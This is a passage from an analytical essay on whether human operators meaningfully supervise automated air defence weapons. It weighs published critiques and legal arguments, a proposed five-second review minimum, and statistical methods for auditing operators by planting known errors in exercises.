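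The table can't show how often supervision works. These cases are public because they went badly wrong. Armed forces seldom publish details of a correct engagement, and even more rarely report that an operator vetoed a shot in time, since a vetoed shot leaves no wreckage and often leads to no investigation.

People chose to fire in four of the five wrongful engagements, but without the total number of engagements of each kind, these cases can't show whether human approval or automatic fire has the higher error rate. If crews had carried out 1,000 engagements with human approval and 50 automatically, for example, four mistakes in the first group would be an error rate of 0.4 per cent, and one in the second would be 2 per cent.

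*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems and examines the human role in four that shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become effectively meaningless in some situations. The cases support that limited claim well, but they can't show how common such situations are, because Bode and Watts did not compare them with similar engagements in which supervision succeeded.

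The investigations do contain hints of such successes. Fogarty's figures include 150 challenges to aircraft in a month, and the public report mentions no shots at any of them. Air Force Times reports that Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, without explaining why. If a sailor recognised the mistake and stopped the shot, a full account of how they did so could be as useful for training as the account of the shootdown.

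Patriot's record in 2003 is unusual because it includes successful engagements. The Army Research Laboratory says 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements were fratricides, meaning they hit friendly forces. This matches the two friendly aircraft and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot apparently shot down (2 of 11). But with so few engagements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 2 to 52 per cent.

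The danger looks much smaller when measured per flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, and Patriot shot down an aircraft on roughly 1 in 20,000 of them. Many of those flights never came within range of a battery, so the risk to those that did was higher. The 18 per cent figure is the one a commander needs when deciding how far to trust a Patriot launch, but neither figure gives the risk per flight within range, which a pilot needs to plan a route.

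## Judging whether the supervision is real

Patriot's record in 2003 shows how often its launches hit friendly aircraft, but not how many more they would have hit without human supervision. A crew that approved launches without checking could have produced the same record as one that checked carefully but had poor information. Researchers, lawyers and officers disagree about whether supervisors really control these defences, and about how much that matters if other people have already made the important decisions.

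### The argument that control has become meaningless

Bode and Watts argue that an operator's control means little if the system is too fast and complex for the operator to deliberate about a target. They also argue that control has shrunk over time because armed forces handed one task after another to machines without reconsidering the overall result. At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems, so Bode and Watts think everyday use of these systems is setting an unspoken standard for how little control is acceptable in other weapons.

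They are right about speed in some engagements. One person facing the 20 fast drones in the earlier example has 0.6 seconds for each, which is too short to deliberate. The same person at the same console has 65 seconds for a single slow drone. It therefore makes little sense to call human control of a particular weapon real or meaningless in general.

The claim that human control has shrunk is harder to support, because it requires a comparison with what people could do before. A sailor aiming a gun by hand at a missile 7 seconds away didn't deliberate either, and would probably have missed. To show a decline, researchers would have to compare the human role across several versions of one system, used against the same kind of target.

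Bode and Watts add that when a system works at machine speed, a required approval becomes a time-limited veto in practice. The two are much alike for an operator who approves everything by reflex, but if the operator does nothing, only the system with a veto fires.

The most useful part of their study is a list of what an operator needs for control to be meaningful:

- an understanding of how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses
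- an understanding of the situation
- the ability to question the system's choice instead of trusting it too much

The operator should also be able to abort the use of force. Bode and Watts want international law to require all this, and warn that good training is necessary but can't guarantee it. An outsider can check each item at a particular base, unlike the general charge of meaninglessness.

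### Judgement exercised before the attack

The main reply to the critics is that people exercise control earlier, when they write the rules, draw the zones and choose the mode. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, develops this argument in *The End of the Loop*, an article in a Georgetown University law journal. He agrees with the critics that a "human in the loop" proves little, since that person may not be paying attention. He proposes instead that control is meaningful if a person can understand and shape a system's outcomes.

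In his account, people can do this by designing and testing a system, operating it, or overseeing it, and less control at one stage calls for more at another. The C-RAM gun is his example of control through design. Even when it fires by itself, it relies on the judgement of the engineers who worked out what an incoming round looks like. DiNapoli quotes the conclusion that "it is humans, not algorithms, who truly make the targeting decision".

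That describes fire at mortar rounds reasonably well, because the engineers could foresee nearly everything that would match their definition. It describes fire at aircraft much less well. The people who wrote the hypothetical drone rule described earlier, with its five sensible conditions, made a decision about a class of objects. They never decided to shoot at a light aircraft with no military transponder that happened to fit that class.

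DiNapoli also drops the requirement that a person be able to intervene. Of the four earlier definitions he compares, published between 2014 and 2017, those from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the campaign group Article 36 and the Red Cross include it, and only the one from the Center for a New American Security does not. He thinks the requirement is too narrow and at odds with what states already do. But states' use of weapons too fast for anyone to stop doesn't show that anyone controls those weapons, only that governments accept them.

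His version of oversight has a similar weakness. He argues that a person who can't follow every drone in a swarm still has control if they can see the results and correct the swarm's behaviour. On a base, this supervisor might prevent the second wrongful engagement but not the first, which could be against an airliner.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as understanding a system. DiNapoli argues that people can understand software through extensive testing even if they can't trace its inner workings, much as Kepler described the motion of the planets before Newton explained it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, replies in effect that machine learning differs from the if-then rules in older versions of Aegis and Patriot. Engineers can trace why an if-then rule fired, whereas a learned classifier can fail without warning when conditions change.

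The thermal drone detectors described earlier gave far more false alerts on unfamiliar footage, which supports ARI on this point. Kepler's planets kept to the same orbits, but a detector moved to another base has to work with different birds, weather and air traffic. Testing can give people real control in advance, provided the test conditions resemble those where the weapon will be used.

### If approval can't be the main safeguard

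The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), by Michael Carey of the American Society for AI, goes further than DiNapoli. Carey argues that approval of each shot can't be the primary safeguard because it works only if the operator is connected to the weapon, has time to think and isn't overloaded. In his view, the fighting in Ukraine has made all three conditions unreliable. He argues that commanders should therefore take responsibility for the decisions they can make slowly, namely which program a weapon runs and how much autonomy it has in each area and period.

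Carey writes mostly about attack drones, and his argument applies only partly to bases. Jamming often cuts the link to a drone many kilometres away, but a base's gun may be connected to its operator by a short cable. Carey treats warships as an easier case because they move slowly and have many people for each weapon. Operators at a base are just as short of time and attention during a raid, but not when a single slow drone approaches.

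Carey also claims that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is "worse than none at all". The earlier figures for a quiet night don't support this, since even an operator who wrongly accepted 65 per cent of false flags prevented about a third of the expected loss of friendly aircraft. He would be right if having an operator made everyone else careless, for example if a commander skipped the review of the settings because "there's an operator anyway". But that risk is a much better reason to review the settings than to remove the operator.

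Lieutenant General Gainey, a US Army commander, argued more directly for speed in 2025. Reporting his remarks, Defense One wrote in its headline that drone defences would need to "act first, ask later", which was the outlet's wording. The tasks Gainey listed for automation stop at choosing the interceptor, so a person could still approve the launch. However, the article adds that future defences must be accurate and trustworthy enough to work without a human.

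Gainey expects drone swarms to become large enough to overwhelm current defences. If so, requiring a person to approve each shot will let more attackers through, as it did in the earlier raid example. This is a real drawback of human approval, but it does not show that the software can identify aircraft correctly. Gainey also said, though the headline rather obscures it, that adding sensors, intelligence and people was more important than relying on autonomy alone.

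### A five-second minimum

ARI has proposed the most specific remedy, a law requiring at least five seconds for human review before a lethal autonomous engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum if the mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. ARI argues that with less time, supervision turns into "rubber-stamping". It says operators also need training, a clear display and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

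ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* would apply the minimum to non-time-critical decisions about people or "platforms", such as boats and aircraft. It would exempt vehicle protection systems, C-RAM and other defences against incoming munitions. These exemptions are sensible in themselves, because a five-second pause could use up much of the time available against a mortar round.

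But they also remove much of the protection around a base. In four of the five wrongful engagements described earlier, the crew or the system identified the target as an incoming missile. The exemption would have covered all four if it depended on what the defenders believed at the time. In the fifth, the Vincennes case, the captain already had more than three minutes. Attack drones are also hard to classify, because a drone that explodes on impact is a munition, one that flies home is a platform, and the two can look the same on radar.

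The evidence for the number is thin. ARI relies largely on research about drivers taking over from automated cars, and says people can't build even minimal awareness in less than about three seconds and gain little after seven. Its main source is *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, in which Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 young drivers animated clips of a motorway with four or six other cars. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, the drivers placed the cars on a plan of the road and indicated whether each was faster or slower than their own.

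The drivers' accuracy about the layout stopped improving somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, but their accuracy about speed was still improving at 20 seconds. None of the clips lasted five seconds, so the experiment did not directly test that figure. The drivers also had unlimited time to place the cars afterwards and never had to decide whether to brake, whereas an air defence operator has to understand the situation and act on it within the same period.

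Other driving research is mixed. Lu and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers with five seconds' warning of a hazard did considerably better than those with two. They also cite *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, which compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds in a simulator. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds to notice a possible hidden pedestrian as reliably as people who had been driving all along. The hidden pedestrian is probably the closer match to a friendly helicopter among drones, because the operator has to look for something the display doesn't flag.

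For the upper limit, ARI cites a Canadian report by Bryant and Smith (2011), *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*. According to ARI, the report found that identification suffered when information about positions arrived about ten seconds late. A map that is ten seconds out of date can mislead a soldier, but this doesn't mean that ten seconds of thought is too long.

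ARI says that the Patriot operator in the Tornado shootdown had less than ten seconds from detection to impact, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. ARI's figure, if correct, would count against its proposed five-second minimum, because ARI says that ten seconds was too short for a trained operator to override the system. ARI acknowledges that five seconds might not have prevented the shootdown, and describes the minimum as a precondition for judgement, not a guarantee.

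The earlier examples suggest that five seconds would rarely be enough for a proper check. The officer who needed six seconds to notice a mistake and stop the shot would be a second too late. The proposal also sets a minimum pause for each engagement without limiting how many can be pending at once. If the system recommends firing at 20 drones at once, all 20 pauses can run simultaneously, leaving the operator a quarter of a second per drone.

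The pause can also weaken the defence. Against the fast drone in the earlier example, the crew would have time for a second shot only if it decided within 1.7 seconds, so a five-second pause would rule that shot out. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of success and failures are independent, the drone's chance of getting through would rise from 9 to 30 per cent.

A minimum review time could still be worthwhile, mainly because it would make somebody justify removing the person. It would also prevent designs that allow half a second for review when nothing requires such haste. A better minimum would be the time trained operators actually take to check a track, multiplied by the number of tracks each operator must check. The law would also have to state what happens when the time runs out. ARI wants human approval to be the default, but a pause alone could equally end with the system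 firing because nobody objected.

### Questions an auditor can answer

An auditor could take a particular engagement, real or simulated, and ask whether the human supervisor could have stopped it if it had been wrong. The auditor could learn more this way than by asking whether control is "meaningful", which invites an argument about the word.

| Question | Useful evidence | What a "no" might look like |
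|---|---|---|
| Could this person have known? | A recording of the display, and a test of what the operator knows about the system's weaknesses | The helicopter's flight plan was on a computer in another room |
| Did they have time? | The times of the recommendation and the last chance to stop, and the number of other tracks waiting | Twenty recommendations arrived within 5 seconds |
| Did they have authority? | Written orders, and the operators' own account of what they may stop | The operator had to ask an officer who was on another call |
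| Was there a working way to stop the fire? | Timed tests from the order to its effect | The order reached the launcher after the missile had left |
| Had anyone reviewed the settings? | The version in use, with names, dates and test results | The base was using settings from its previous location |

Supervision is effective only if the conditions in the first four questions all hold at once, since a person who knows about the mistake but can't stop the gun can't prevent the harm any more than one who doesn't know. If each condition holds in 90 per cent of engagements, and they are independent, all four hold in only about 66 per cent. A unit could therefore score well on every question in the audit and still have no effective supervisor in about a third of engagements.

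An auditor cannot answer the question about authority from the orders alone. An operator may have permission to stop any shot but believe that a mistaken veto would end their career. The auditor should ask what happened to the last person who wrongly vetoed a shot.

The fifth question comes from the defenders' side of the dispute. If nobody had time to act, the auditor should stop counting the operator as a safeguard and examine the earlier decisions much more closely. The Lieber Institute article suggests questions for this, including whether the commander classified the area correctly and whether the system was honestly certified. ARI would help the auditor by requiring suppliers to provide a document listing each system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses.

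DiNapoli gives a naval example of why an audit should examine more than the operator. In 2017 the destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. A confusing display on an air defence console could also make errors more likely, and replacing the operator would not fix the display.

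### Why agreement with the machine proves little

Units can easily calculate how often operators accept the system's recommendations. An operator who accepts 99 per cent of them may be checking carefully and finding that the system is nearly always right, or may have stopped checking. The table shows what four operators would do with the same 1,000 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong.

| Operator | Recommendations accepted | Wrong ones stopped | Correct ones rejected |
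|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects one in 100 at random | 990 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Catches three-quarters of the errors | 992.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Checks perfectly | 990 | 10 | 0 |

The perfect checker and the person who rejects at random agree with the system at exactly the same rate, and the operator who accepts everything agrees only one percentage point more often. A low rate isn't reassuring either, because it may mean the operator distrusts a good system and is letting attackers through.

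An auditor can learn more from response times. An approval given 0.3 seconds after the recommendation appeared can't have followed a check of the camera and the flight plans. A slow approval is less conclusive, since the operator may have been answering the radio. The auditor can also compare clear cases with doubtful ones. An operator who takes 2 seconds over an obvious attacker and 9 seconds over a drone on the helicopter route is probably looking at the evidence, while one who takes 2 seconds over both probably isn't.

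When the operator has only a veto, shots that go ahead have no response time to record. The log should then record what was on the screen, how many other tracks were waiting, and which tracks the operator opened, because a track that nobody opened almost certainly went unchecked.

Veto records are useful if someone finds out afterwards what each aircraft was. Ten vetoes could be ten saved helicopters or ten drones that the crew let through. A long period with no vetoes could mean that the system is excellent or that the crew is inattentive. To tell which, the auditor needs recommendations that are known to be wrong.

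### Planting errors in exercises

In an invented example, instructors plant 60 wrong recommendations in a series of simulated raids, such as one to fire on a friendly helicopter that the system has labelled a drone. The crew stops 45 of them, or 75 per cent, before the simulated weapon fires. With only 60 trials, the 95 per cent interval for the crew's true rate runs from about 63 to 84 per cent.

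In the earlier comparison for a quiet night, a crew that catches 75 per cent of wrong recommendations would reduce the expected loss of friendly aircraft from 0.7 to about 0.18, or to between 0.11 and 0.26 if the true rate lies within the interval. Supervision by this crew is clearly real, because it prevents most of the losses, but it is far from the perfect checking that the example first assumed.

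The commander should set the pass mark before the test, because almost any score can look acceptable afterwards. If the base needs good evidence of a catch rate above 90 per cent, a crew must catch at least 59 of the 60 planted errors. Halving the width of the confidence interval would take about four times as many planted errors.

A single percentage can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 60 errors involved 20 helicopters, 20 light aircraft and 20 friendly drones. The crew could score 45 by catching every error involving helicopters and light aircraft but only 5 of those involving drones. More training on helicopters would then be a waste of time, and the base should probably improve its launch reports for drones.

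The test also has to include correct recommendations, since a crew that vetoed everything would catch all 60 errors. If the same raids contained 540 correct recommendations and the crew rejected 27 of them, it would be refusing 5 per cent of the shots it should take. Instructors should also include hostile drones that the system fails to announce, so that the test measures how well the crew notices missed attackers as well as how well it prevents wrongful engagements.

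Sixty errors in 600 recommendations is one in ten, far more than a good system would make. A crew that meets errors so often will stay suspicious, whereas people catch fewer errors when a machine is nearly always right, so the 75 per cent probably overstates the share a crew would catch in ordinary service. At a more realistic error rate of one in 100, a test would need 6,000 recommendations to include 60 errors, or 120 exercises with 50 recommendations each. A base could spread these over a year or more and combine the results of several crews, although the average would then be a weaker guide to how any one crew performs.

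The interval also treats the 60 errors as independent. If the instructors planted 20 in each of three raids and the crew became confused in one of them, most of the misses would have a single cause. The 60 trials might then contain no more information than 20 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 53 to 89 per cent. Planting one or two errors in each of many exercises gives a more reliable result.

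### When the attack is real

Instructors can make a test more realistic by running it without notice at the end of a night watch, with a failed IFF display and several people talking on the radio, but they can't make the crew believe it is about to die. Fear might sharpen attention or narrow it to the nearest drone, and no exercise can show which would happen to a particular crew.

Planted errors are also limited to mistakes that somebody has thought of. Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had to explain an IFF reply that had probably come from another aircraft on the ground, and few instructors would have invented that error. An enemy may cause several problems at once, for instance by jamming the communications that the crew would use to check a doubtful track.

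Records from real engagements avoid these problems but contain few cases. If a unit has three correct vetoes and one wrongful engagement on record, its catch rate is again 75 per cent, but the interval runs from about 30 to 95 per cent. The rate is also too high if the unit leaves out wrong shots that missed.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the night. Suppose the crew's catch rate falls by half in a real attack, from 75 to 37.5 per cent. Requiring approval would still be the better choice on the quiet night, because it would prevent more than a third of the expected loss of friendly aircraft without causing any attacks to be missed. In the raid by 20 drones, automatic fire would still be better, since it would stop almost ten more drones with little risk to the one friendly helicopter.

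The catch rate could change the choice between individual approval and automatic fire on a night with eight slow drones and ten friendly aircraft. Under the same assumptions as before, individual approval would let through about 1.4 more drones than automatic fire, because one person has time to check only six tracks. With a catch rate of 75 per cent, approval would be worth letting those extra drones through if losing a friendly aircraft were at least 25 times as bad as letting a drone through. With a rate of 37.5 per cent, it would have to be about 35 times as bad. A commander who judged it 30 times as bad would need to know the crew's catch rate in a real attack, but could only estimate it from exercises.
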